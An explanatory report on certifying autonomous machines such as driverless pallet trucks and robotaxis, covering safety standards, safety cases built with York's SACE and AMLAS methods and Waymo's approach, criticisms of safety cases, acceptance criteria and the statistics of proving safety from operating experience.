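# Certifying AI agents that act in physical systems

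## What it means to certify a machine that acts on its own

Certification is a decision by an authorised body that people may sell or operate a system under stated conditions, based on stated evidence. Aircraft, lifts and medical devices have needed it in one form or another for decades. The same decision now comes up for machines that act physically without a person approving each step, such as driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots. These machines are harder to certify, partly because much of their behaviour comes from training on data and partly because their makers keep changing the software after certification.

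One example is a driverless pallet truck in a warehouse where people also walk. It fetches a pallet from the racking, drives down an aisle, sets the load down at the dispatch bay and goes back for the next one. Nobody steers it or confirms each trip. The International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for such trucks, ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), covers machines from old-fashioned automated carts to "autonomous mobile robots", but excludes trucks that a person drives by remote control and trucks that only follow a rail.

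The truck is an autonomous system, a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An AI agent is an autonomous system whose choices come from a trained model that pursues a task over many steps. A truck that follows a programmed route and stops when a laser scanner detects an obstacle is not an AI agent, because it follows rules that an engineer wrote. It would be an AI agent if a trained model had the task of clearing the dispatch bay by six o'clock and worked out which pallets to move, in what order and by which route.

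The machine's permission covers what it may do, where, when, with which equipment, and whose approval it doesn't need. The warehouse might let it carry up to a tonne, in the aisles but not on the loading dock, on both shifts, only with a working scanner, and without a supervisor's approval for each trip. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a loaded truck moving towards a person. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

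*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the fixed order in which machine builders reduce risk under ISO 12100, the general machinery standard. Builders first design the hazard out or reduce it, for example by limiting a truck to walking pace so that it hits less hard. If that isn't enough, they add protective devices, such as a scanner that stops the truck when someone steps into its path. Warnings and instructions come last because they protect only the people who read them. A worker may still step out from behind a rack within the truck's stopping distance, too close for the scanner to prevent a collision. The risk that remains after all these measures is called residual risk, and whoever certifies the truck accepts it on behalf of the people working near it.

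The size of that remainder depends on where the truck runs. The operational design domain (ODD), a term from driverless cars, is the set of conditions, such as place, speed and weather, for which a system is designed. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, gives the example of a mobile robot validated for the lighting, floors and foot traffic of a mapped warehouse aisle, but not for loading docks or construction sites. Similarly, ISO 3691-4 is written for level, smooth, prepared floors and excludes the added hazards of freezers, explosive atmospheres and public roads. It also classifies space by who can be there. A confined zone is an enclosure that should keep everybody out, a restricted zone keeps out only people without authorisation, and a public zone is open to anyone, trained or not. The standard does not cover the added hazards of trucks for public zones, so a truck's conformity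 in a warehouse does not carry over to the shop next door.

### What certification is not

A test measures what the truck does under set conditions. For example, an engineer puts a dummy leg in its path and records whether it stops. The result describes how that truck behaved with that dummy on that floor. The truck conforms to a standard if it meets every requirement in the standard that applies to it, which will include passing certain tests. It can conform without anyone outside the company having checked. A declaration is the maker's signed statement that its truck conforms. How far the declaration can be trusted depends on the maker's competence and on what happens to makers who sign falsely.

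The distinction matters in practice because people often describe a machine as "certified to" a standard when nobody has certified it. For example, makers can follow UL 4600, the main American standard for arguing that a self-driving vehicle is safe, without hiring its publisher or any other outside assessor, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. An outside assessment would add an independent check, but it counts as certification in the sense used here only if an unfavorable result can prevent the machine from being sold or used.

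A licence to operate goes to a particular operator for a particular service. A city could license one driverless taxi company and reject another that uses the same model of car, because the second maintains its fleet badly or has nobody to send when a car gets stuck.

### Why the older practice worked

Engineers used to write a specification of what a machine should do, programmers turned it into code, and testers checked the code against it. A driver, pilot or machine operator could notice problems the specification had missed and take over. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the traditional situation for aircraft, cars and factory robots.

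Standards for functional safety, the field that deals with malfunctions of control systems, made certification routine. Adler and Klaes explain that an engineer rates the risk that would exist if a given function failed. One table converts the rating into a Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 for the mildest risk to 4 for the most severe, and other tables list the measures each level requires at each step of software development. An auditor can then check that the developers took those measures. But the reasoning for why these measures make the machine safe is never written down. It depends on assumptions made by the standard's writers, above all that safety functions are simple. The routine works for a function that is simple, such as a light barrier that triggers a shutdown.

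Removing the driver does not by itself undermine any of this. London's Docklands Light Railway has run under automatic control for decades, and McDermid and colleagues count it among the autonomous systems with a good safety record. Barriers control human access to the track, and a signalling system controls the traffic. The railway has no driver, but engineers specified its behaviour and its setting is largely predictable. The same is true of a driverless pallet truck in a confined zone. When people walk in the aisle and a trained model handles perception and planning, certification can no longer rely on specified behaviour or a predictable setting either.

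### What fails, and why

Learned behaviour has no written specification. McDermid and colleagues explain that in machine learning, developers expose a system to data about a task and never define the objective directly. The trained model therefore contains no line that reads "stop for a person". *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) is the record of a seminar of safety engineers and researchers in Germany. It notes that a requirement refers to things such as pedestrians, while a neural network works on collections of pixels, and that there is no established way to map one onto the other. A tester can still count how often the truck stops, but she cannot go through the requirement clause by clause and find where the model carries it out.

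Adler and Klaes doubt that the standards could simply add tables for machine learning. The existing tables state no measurable effect that their software measures must achieve, so a new table would have nothing to match. The numerical targets that do exist also seem out of reach. A safety function at SIL 4 may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, while models for common classification tasks misclassify roughly between one case in ten and one in a thousand, even after their developers have applied the usual remedies. The lowest of these error rates is still ten times the highest failure rate allowed at SIL 4.

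The comparison is only rough. The SIL figures apply to random hardware faults, as Adler and Klaes point out, and each step down in level allows a failure rate ten times higher, so a good classifier may be adequate for some functions. A truck's camera also takes many pictures of the same worker, and misreading one need not cause a collision. But the pictures share the same light and the same half-hidden figure, so errors will tend to occur together, and averaging helps less than it would if they were independent. The objection still holds for functions where a failure can be fatal.

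Tests are less reliable in an open setting because they cover only the situations that somebody thought of. In a closed setting, those can be nearly all the situations that arise. Adler and Klaes contrast this with an open work yard, where mobile robots operate among bicycles and other moving things. A robot that can only make an emergency stop needs to know little about what is in front of it, but one that swerves has to anticipate where a cyclist is going. If the engineers never considered cyclists, the swerve may be wrong even though the software did exactly what they specified. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that a learned system produces a decision even in situations that nobody could foresee, and they call verifying these decisions an unsolved challenge.

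Part of the difficulty is that people never spell out the goal in full. In McDermid and colleagues' example, someone driving from York to London fills in the details on the way, such as when to let a van out of a side road or how to interpret a policeman's wave. A machine that takes over the driving has to make these small decisions too, but without a human driver's understanding of the world. Their analysis therefore looks for errors both in the machine's picture of its surroundings and in the decisions it makes when that picture is correct. The machine may mistake a crouching person for a stack of cartons, or it may correctly register the person and still pass at full speed with a hand's breadth to spare.

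With no operator present, nobody can step in when the machine fails, whether the fault is exotic or as ordinary as a lost radio link or a dead motor, which a person on site would know how to handle. McDermid and colleagues also want makers to show that the system stays safe outside its intended conditions when handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical. That safety depends on the fallback, which is what the system does to reach a safe state when it can no longer perform its task. A pallet truck's fallback is usually to stop, but it could block a fire exit by doing so. Adler and Klaes make the general point that a shutdown can itself be dangerous in the wrong situation.

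Researchers disagree, at least in emphasis, about how much of the old method survives. McDermid and colleagues hold that established principles, such as the search for single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers need to supplement their methods. Adler and Klaes think that the tables can hardly carry over to machine learning at all. These positions are compatible. The old tables still fit a simple scanner that stops the truck without using any machine learning, and a warehouse can achieve safety that way if it accepts many needless stops. The tables no longer work once the makers want the trained model itself to decide when stopping is unnecessary, which is often the commercial reason for having the model.

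### Three questions that people run together

Whether the truck is safe enough now, who is entitled to decide that, and how long the decision remains valid are separate questions. If the truck has worked for a year without touching anyone, that is some evidence that it is safe enough. But the evidence concerns last year's software and layout, and it does not entitle the maker to decide what risk the warehouse staff should bear. Similarly, if a certified truck crushes a worker's foot, that does not show that the wrong body made the decision. The decision may even have been correct, because the certifier accepted some residual risk and one injury may be consistent with it.

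Even within a single warehouse, Adler and Klaes distinguish between the safety claims that different companies have to support. The supplier of a detection component claims that the component has certain safety properties. The manufacturer claims that the truck is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the warehouse operator claims that it is acceptably safe for its actual use on that floor. Each claim depends on assumptions that somebody else must keep true. In their example, an infrared camera detects workers by body heat, which works as long as the heat gets through their clothing. The manufacturer may therefore have to restrict what people on site can wear, and only the warehouse operator can enforce that restriction.

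A sound decision about the same camera can become outdated. If the warehouse issues thick insulated jackets in November, the claim about the truck may become false even though nobody has changed the truck. New racking that hides people until the last moment can have the same effect, as can a software update. Troubitsyna and colleagues conclude that the safety argument for an autonomous system has to keep up with quick release cycles and changes in its surroundings. The ODD sets the boundary of the permission, so a vague ODD makes the certificate equally vague. The experts at Troubitsyna and colleagues' seminar called the lack of specification and consistency in the industry's ODDs a critical issue, and they saw no common understanding yet of what risk is acceptable when a system leaves its ODD.

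### The main standards for road vehicles

Cars have the most developed set of standards, and four of them come up again and again.

- ISO 26262, in the edition that ISO (2018) published, deals with faults: hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as a braking controller that sends no signal.
- ISO 21448, from ISO (2022), fills the gap that remains when nothing has broken, and covers hazards that arise because the specification was incomplete or the sensors and algorithms were not good enough for the situation.
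- ISO/PAS 8800, from ISO (2024), takes up the AI components inside the vehicle, with the insufficient outputs and errors of trained models as its subject, and describes properties from which a maker can build a claim that the risk is not unreasonable.
- UL 4600, the common name of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the whole argument, with principles and processes for building and evaluating the case that a vehicle is safe when no human supervises it.

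*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) says the first two are not enough for the upper levels of driving automation, where the system does the driving. It names UL 4600 and ISO 5083, another document on automated driving, to complement them.

Most of these documents are under revision. The second edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but ISO lists 14 October 2026 as the start of a twelve-week ballot on a draft successor to Part 10, the guidelines, and gives the same date for Part 8. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is also still current, and ISO lists a working draft of its successor from July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is a lighter kind of document than a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October registered a project for general requirements within a new multi-part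 series on AI safety in road vehicles. The third edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, was still the most recent in mid-2026.

None of the three ISO documents applies to the pallet truck, which is not a road vehicle, but their ideas can apply to other machines. A committee draft at ISO applies the approach of ISO 21448 to earth-moving machinery, and UL presents UL 4600 as a standard for autonomous products that move, in mining and agriculture as well as on the road. The requirements of UL 4600 are also easier to apply to different machines than a list of tests would be. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) contrasts it with the publisher's traditional standards because it requires the maker to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated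 setting.

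## The safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, along with their context and assumptions. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the truck stops before it reaches a person in its path". Evidence is any record that bears on the claim, such as a test result, a calculation or an inspection report. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For example, forty tests in which the truck stopped in front of a dummy support the claim about people only if the dummy resembles people in the ways that affect the sensors, and the argument has to include reasons to think it does. The context specifies which truck, software and building the claim covers. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, such as that the floor is dry.

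In a safety case, the maker has to explain why forty stops were enough and why nobody tested for a person lying down. A test report would record the forty stops, and a compliance checklist would show that the maker carried out the steps in a standard, but neither would have to include these reasons. An assessor who finds the reasons weak can reject the safety case even though the truck passed every test.

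UL 4600 sets a minimum list of topics for the safety case but lets the maker decide how to generate, format and structure it (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, 2023). One clause, for example, covers recharging, towing and maintenance, when the vehicle is not on a trip but can still hurt someone. Two makers can follow the standard and produce very different cases, so an assessor has to judge the reasoning in each case from scratch.

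*Safety Cases*, a 2020 manuscript by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the use of safety cases to the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Offshore oil operators faced a similar requirement after the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, and in Britain new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before approval. Writing the argument out in full is a more recent practice. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed ways to draw arguments as diagrams, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal reasoning. York's version, Goal Structuring Notation, puts the main claim at the top of a tree and the evidence at the bottom.

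### York's method, stage by stage

York has since published a method specifically for autonomous systems. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages, each producing a set of documents and the part of the safety argument that connects them. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The case supports this claim with separate arguments about the system's behaviour inside and outside its intended operating context.

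In the first stage, engineers describe that context by writing down what the machine does on its own, the conditions it will meet (the ODD, in car terms) and the scenarios that can unfold there. A description of an office that lists only "walls" is too coarse, because a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent one. But if engineers record every detail, there are too many combinations to analyse. In an open setting such as a city street, no list of scenarios can be complete. Engineers can check theirs against recordings from machines already in service, but if they still miss a scenario, nobody looks for its hazards, so it gets no safety measures later.

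In the second stage, engineers look for hazards by examining the machine's decisions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot following a planned path, which also fits the pallet truck. For each decision, the engineers compare what is in the path, what the robot has detected and what it could do next.

| Object in the path | Detected | Robot's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
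| Yes | Yes | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continues at lower speed | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Changes path, keeping a safe distance | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stops and waits | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Continues at lower speed | Less severe collision |
| Yes | No | Stops and waits | Possible obstruction |
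| No | No | Continues at the same speed | Safe |

The table includes collisions with objects that the robot has correctly detected, which testing the sensors alone would not reveal. False alarms can be dangerous too. If a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, the car behind may run into it.

The third stage turns the hazards into a "safe operating concept", which defines "sufficiently safe" and sets requirements that together deal with every hazardous scenario. Each requirement describes behaviour observable from outside the machine. For example, a car must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The requirement doesn't mention the car's own brakes because the designers haven't yet decided how the brakes, sensors and software will share the job. The concept can also include narrower operating conditions for when something has gone wrong. A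 passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue to a safe place, but only slowly.

The next three stages repeat at every level of the design, from the whole machine down to its parts. In the fourth, engineers divide each requirement among the parts and explain why the divided requirements together preserve the original intent, since a line linking them on a diagram is not enough. In the fifth, they justify the design. Two identical cameras have the same weaknesses, so a spare helps only if it differs from the original. A runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the machine's behaviour during operation, is useful only if someone can state the limits it should enforce. Hawkins and colleagues count stating those limits among the biggest difficulties with monitors.

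In the sixth stage, engineers look for dangers that the design itself introduces. A machine can meet all its requirements and still do something harmful that no requirement covers. They go through each component with prompts such as "less" (the system detects fewer objects than there are) and "erroneous but credible" (the output is wrong but looks right). They might find that the cameras that keep a shuttle away from the footpath work badly in low, bright sun.

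The seventh stage covers what the machine does outside its ODD. The machine first has to recognise that it has left. A farm robot approved for rain but not snow may not detect when sleet turns to snow. One remedy is to add a margin, so that a drone able to fly in winds below 15 km/h treats 12 km/h as its limit. The maker also has to decide what the machine does next. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car cannot change the weather, so it needs another way to reduce the risk.

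The eighth stage, verification, supplies evidence that the machine meets its requirements. Results from tests on the real machine are easy to relate to how it will be used, but the tests cover few situations. Simulation covers more, including some too dangerous to stage, but someone has to show that it resembles the real world. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a model of the machine always has certain properties. The proof doesn't show that the model matches the machine, so Hawkins and colleagues advise using it together with testing.

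SACE has several limits, the first of which is that it takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. It covers how a machine interacts with others, such as when two trucks meet in an aisle, but not the extra safety questions raised when several machines work together on a task. Its top claim covers the machine's whole life, but its activities end when the machine goes into service. Following SACE alone therefore supports that claim only at release, and someone has to keep it true afterwards. York has also published a broader framework, the BIG argument, which covers the technical and social sides of a whole AI system, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*.

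### Claims about a trained model

SACE stops at the requirements for individual components. For components that are trained models, its companion method, Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), continues from there. AMLAS covers the model's role in the system and its safety requirements, then its data, training and verification, and finally its installation in the machine.

Suppose the pallet truck uses a neural network to find people in camera images. The requirement that the truck stop before it reaches a person does not apply directly to the network, which only labels images. Engineers have to translate it into a measurable requirement, for example that the network finds 99.9% of people between two and six metres away, including crouching ones, in the light of this warehouse. They then have to justify the translation, including why they chose 99.9% and whether a miss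 in one image matters if the network finds the person in the next. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such gaps in meaning between one level of requirements and the next can be wider in autonomous systems than in traditional ones.

The claim that the network meets the requirement depends on several other claims. The training images have to resemble what the truck's camera will see on site. The test images have to be ones the developers didn't use in training, or the score will overstate how well the network performs. And the network has to perform on the truck's own computer as it did in the laboratory. Since a trained model has no written rule for an assessor to inspect, the case relies on measured performance and on reasons to expect the same performance on site. Those reasons can be sound for the aisles where the maker collected the images but not apply to a cold store where everybody wears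 a hood.

### A case for the pallet truck

Suppose the maker claims that its truck does not injure people in this warehouse. Nobody can rule out every injury, so the context has to define the claim, for instance as a risk of injury no higher than a stated level that the people responsible have accepted. The context also specifies the truck, its software release, its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, its maximum load of a tonne and the aisles where it runs. These figures are illustrative.

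| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the maker knows the ways in which the truck could hit someone here | Decision analysis, site survey, two weeks of recordings from the aisles, review by both shifts | The layout stays as surveyed |
| Detection: the truck detects anyone visible in its path at 1.8 metres or more | Tests with standing, crouching and half-hidden dummies; results on site images kept out of training | Staff keep the sensors clean |
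| Braking: the truck stops within 1.8 metres | Measured stops at full speed and full load; brake inspections | The floor is dry |
| Blind corners: where racking hides people until they are closer than 1.8 metres, the truck moves too slowly to injure them | Map of rack ends, speed logs, measurements of contact force | Nobody moves the racking |
| Faults: if a part fails or conditions leave the ODD, the truck stops clear of fire exits | Trials in which engineers disable one part at a time; map of places where it must not stop | The map of exits is current |

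The argument connects the rows by dividing the situations in which the truck approaches someone into cases. If the truck is not in working order, the faults row applies. If it is working and the person is visible in time, detection and braking cover the case. If it is working but the person is hidden until too late, the blind-corner row applies. The hazards row supports the claim that there are no other cases. Because the reasoning is written out, a reviewer can see that it does not cover a load falling on a bystander, which would need its own branch.

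The 1.8 metres is the truck's stopping distance plus a margin of 45 centimetres. A truck that travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then slows at a constant rate a stops within a distance of vt + v²/2a. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the truck covers 0.6 metres before the brakes act and 0.75 metres while they do, a total of 1.35 metres.

If it rains while the dispatch door is open, the truck's wheels can carry water into the aisle. If the wet floor halves the braking, the truck needs 2.1 metres to stop. With a tonne on board, it will still be moving at about 0.67 metres per second, a little under half its top speed, when it reaches a person who was 1.8 metres away.

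Every test result in the table is still correct, but the argument no longer holds. Detection at 1.8 metres is now too late, however reliable it is. The truck can't stop in time for someone who steps out two metres ahead, and the map of blind corners doesn't include that spot. The truck also takes longer to stop after a fault. Only one row states the assumption that the floor is dry, but the other rows use the stopping distance that depends on it. Hawkins and colleagues ask that the case explicitly state such assumptions in stopping calculations, and that someone check that they hold.

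The maker can repair the case with a lower speed limit for wet conditions. At 1.1 metres per second the truck needs 1.25 metres to stop on the wet floor, less than it needed at full speed on the dry floor. But the truck needs a signal to slow down. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses its windscreen-wiper sensor as a stand-in for rainfall, and the truck could similarly slow down whenever the dispatch door has been open that day. This replaces the assumption of a dry floor with the assumption that water comes in only through that door. A supervisor can check the new assumption by looking for leaks on a wet morning.

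### How Waymo arranged its case

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has described a safety case whose top claim is that there is no unreasonable risk. In 2020 the company sorted its methods under hardware, behaviour and operations. Favarò and colleagues kept the three groups in 2023 but renamed two of them. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot caused by the position of a sensor. Behavioural hazards come from the way the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards are the other things that can go wrong while the service is running, such as a stranger getting into the car.

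The case covers the whole service, including the driving software, dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance. The three headings overlap. For example, an electronic fault can make the car drive badly. The company still keeps them separate, partly because this helps to organise work between teams.

For behaviour, Waymo classifies each acceptance criterion, the test of whether a risk is acceptable, along five dimensions:

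- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts the conflict or responds to someone else's mistake
- whether the criterion concerns obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the car is fully functional or degraded
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to totals across many.

The classification shows what a method leaves out. One Waymo test programme puts the car into situations where another road user causes the danger, and compares its collision avoidance with that of a model driver. The programme therefore provides no evidence about conflicts that Waymo's car starts or about a car with a failed sensor, and other methods have to cover those cases.

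Each criterion needs two supporting claims, that it is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. Separating them is useful because a company could meet a target that was too easy, or choose a sensible target and measure the car's performance badly. Waymo also assesses whether the criteria together are enough to support the top claim.

York's SACE works down from the context and hazards to the evidence, whereas Waymo began with methods its engineers already used and built claims around them. Favarò and colleagues argue that this ties the case to what happens inside the company. But engineers have methods for the hazards they already know about, so a case built on those methods may miss other hazards. Outsiders can't tell how well Waymo avoided this, because the paper describes how the company constructs its case but doesn't include the case itself.

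### Three objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In her working paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016, also cited as 2011), she raised the problem of confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. She argues that because a safety case is meant to show that a system is safe, its writers know the conclusion before they collect the evidence, so they tend to look for support and give less attention to what would count against it. The regulator then receives evidence selected to persuade, and may come to see the system as its makers do instead of looking for faults. As a result, the case can make everyone more confident in a system with an important flaw that nobody has looked for.

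Hobbs (2015) supports the step about writers, reporting in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The step about regulators is more open to dispute. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the people who assess civil aircraft designs don't suffer from the bias "in spades" if it is such a big problem. He gave no evidence for his assumption that they don't. Still, his question suggests that any assessor who reads a maker's evidence could have the same problem, whether or not the evidence comes as a safety case.

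Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but they reject another common criticism, that engineers write safety cases only after development is over. If engineers start early, much of the work is looking for ways the system could cause harm. They do this in SACE's second stage and again in the sixth, at each level of the design.

Two remedies address the bias directly. The first is to have independent people challenge the case. For high-risk systems, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the people who review the design may have to come from a different organisation. At Waymo, safety experts who had not developed the company's methods wrote the case, the owners of the methods checked it, and another reviewer looked for bias, but all of them worked for Waymo. The second remedy is to include the evidence against a claim in the case. Waymo's template has one column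 for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where the writers state alternatives and explain why they rejected them. This makes omissions easier to spot, but the writers still choose the counter-arguments and can pick weak ones, so the column works best when an outsider can add to it.

The second objection is that a safety case can become paperwork with little connection to the machine. The standard example is the RAF Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. In his 2009 review of the loss, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the document was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and his reminder that safety cases are about managing risk, not assuming safety.

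 *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* also notes that Leveson's criticisms echo his.

The objection depends on three premises. First, an organisation has a reason to produce the document because it needs one to get approval. Second, writing a good document is a different task from making a machine safe, and Favarò and colleagues concede that a well-made argument does not imply a good driving system. Third, once the organisation has its approval, nothing forces it to keep the document consistent with the machine's actual safety. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time on making the system safe.

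The reply concerns the last premise. Early researchers at York and Adelard wanted the safety case to develop with the system and continue throughout its life. For the pallet truck, the warehouse could make a named supervisor responsible for the dry-floor assumption and stop the truck when the floor is wet. Someone would then use the safety case every wet morning. The Nimrod review shows how badly a safety case can fail, but it covers only one aircraft, so it can't establish how often safety cases fail that badly.

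The third objection is that nobody knows how to measure confidence in an argument. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims about the truck, and the top claim needs all of them. The 95% is itself only her judgement. If the doubts are independent, her confidence in all five together is about 77%. If she knows nothing about how the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. The wet floor example shows that they are related, since one false assumption undermines several rows at once.

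Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence, often with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one statement depends on others. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. Proponents usually show an example with a plausible answer, and seldom test the technique in a controlled experiment or against past cases.

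An assessor can judge a safety case without reducing confidence in it to a single number. Under SACE, the writers of a safety case mark the points where the argument depends heavily on something uncertain, such as the completeness of the hazard list, and add a separate argument for trusting it. At Waymo, each method's results come to the release review with a discussion of how strong the evidence is. Both practices show the assessor where the doubt is, but neither sets a limit on how much is acceptable, so two competent assessors can still disagree about the same case.

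### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is no good evidence that safety cases are worth what they cost. Habli and two colleagues reviewed the literature, found very little serious research on the question, and called the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main study they found relied on earlier publications and on interviews with people who work on safety cases. Reports of successful projects amount to detailed anecdotes, and the projects differ too much to compare. The reviewers' verdict carries some weight because all three also helped write SACE and have reason to want the method to work.

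The gap doesn't show that safety cases fail. Habli and colleagues point out that most safety activities lack this kind of evidence because their effects are hard to measure. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, and managers are unlikely to pay to put one system through two approval processes so that researchers can compare them. It is more useful to compare safety cases with other ways of spending the same money. Some critics would rather spend it on detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry. Such standards suit a light barrier better than a trained model that finds people in a busy aisle.

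## How safe is safe enough, and what operating experience can prove

York's method assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, and nobody can judge a safety case without that definition. Four criteria are in common use, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same machine.

Waymo's top-level claim, the absence of unreasonable risk, follows the wording of ISO 26262, which defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a given context. This criterion sets no numerical limit, so the maker has to propose thresholds and defend them.

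Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a more concrete criterion, that the machine be at least as safe as a competent and careful human. This standard is higher than average driving because it excludes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests use a model of such a driver, who is never impaired and always watching the conflict.

A "positive risk balance" means fewer injuries overall than today. Here the comparison is with driving as it actually happens, drunk drivers included.

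British workplace law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Whoever creates the risk has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents is worth. The test doesn't compare the machine with a human, so a machine ten times safer than a person still needs any cheap improvement available.

### A fleet that halves injuries

Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people a year in a city, and a driverless fleet doing the same driving would injure 500. An attentive driver could have done no better in 480 of those cases. In the other 20, the car drives into someone lying in plain view on the road because its software misclassifies the person as debris. These numbers are invented, but such injuries do happen. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a driverless car from Cruise that dragged a pedestrian whom another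 vehicle had thrown into its path.

The fleet has a positive risk balance, and would still have one if the 20 cases were 200. Whether it passes against a careful human driver depends on whether the regulator compares total injuries or individual cases. The fleet passes on total injuries if careful drivers would have injured 600 people in the same traffic, but fails if they would have injured 490, even though it has halved today's number of injuries. If the regulator compares individual cases, the fleet fails in 20 of them whichever figure is right.

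Whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable depends on what reducing it further would involve. If better training data would enable the software to recognise a person lying down, the maker has to provide it and cannot use the 500 injuries avoided as a defence. But if the only remedy is to brake hard for every plastic bag, the maker would have a good reason to refuse, because drivers behind will run into the car and more than 20 people could be injured.

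Unreasonable risk is the hardest of the four to apply. Waymo keeps separate criteria for single events and for totals, so a fleet could pass on totals and fail on the 20 cases. How many such cases are too many is a judgement on which careful reviewers could disagree.

Much of the disagreement is about whether harm avoided for some people can make up for harm done to others. The 500 people who escape injury are real, although nobody can name them, and waiting for a better machine also harms people. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. On the other side, the 20 victims bear a new risk that they didn't choose. The same software also runs in every car, so a failure repeats until somebody fixes it, whereas one driver's lapse doesn't spread to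 other drivers. A lower total can also hide a shift of harm from people in cars to pedestrians.

A regulator could combine the two criteria by refusing any fleet that raises the total and requiring makers to remove failures that can be avoided at reasonable cost. The fleet in the example could then keep running while its maker worked on the 20 cases, unless a temporary restriction, such as not driving at night, would prevent most of them at low cost. This seems better than using either criterion alone, but it requires two kinds of evidence. Investigators find avoidable failures by studying individual cases. The total comes from counting events over many miles, which has statistical limits.

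### What a clean record proves

The pallet truck in the last section stopped in front of a dummy in all forty tests. If its true chance of failing to stop is p, the chance of forty stops in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is still 5% when p is 7.2%. So the tests are compatible with a truck that fails to stop for about one person in fourteen.

The same reasoning works for miles. If harmful events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance is 5% when rn = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after n miles without a harmful event is about 3/n. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of going that far without one. This doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, since that would also depend on how safe the system seemed beforehand.

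A year without any events rules out an average of more than three events a year, but it doesn't rule out lower averages. If a warehouse's trucks hurt nobody last year, that record alone can't exclude the possibility that they injure two people in a typical year. A small fleet will never collect enough operating hours to show that it is safe enough by counting events.

The classic calculation for cars is in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't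 provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they used the binomial distribution, which for events this rare gives practically the same result as dividing 3 by the rate.

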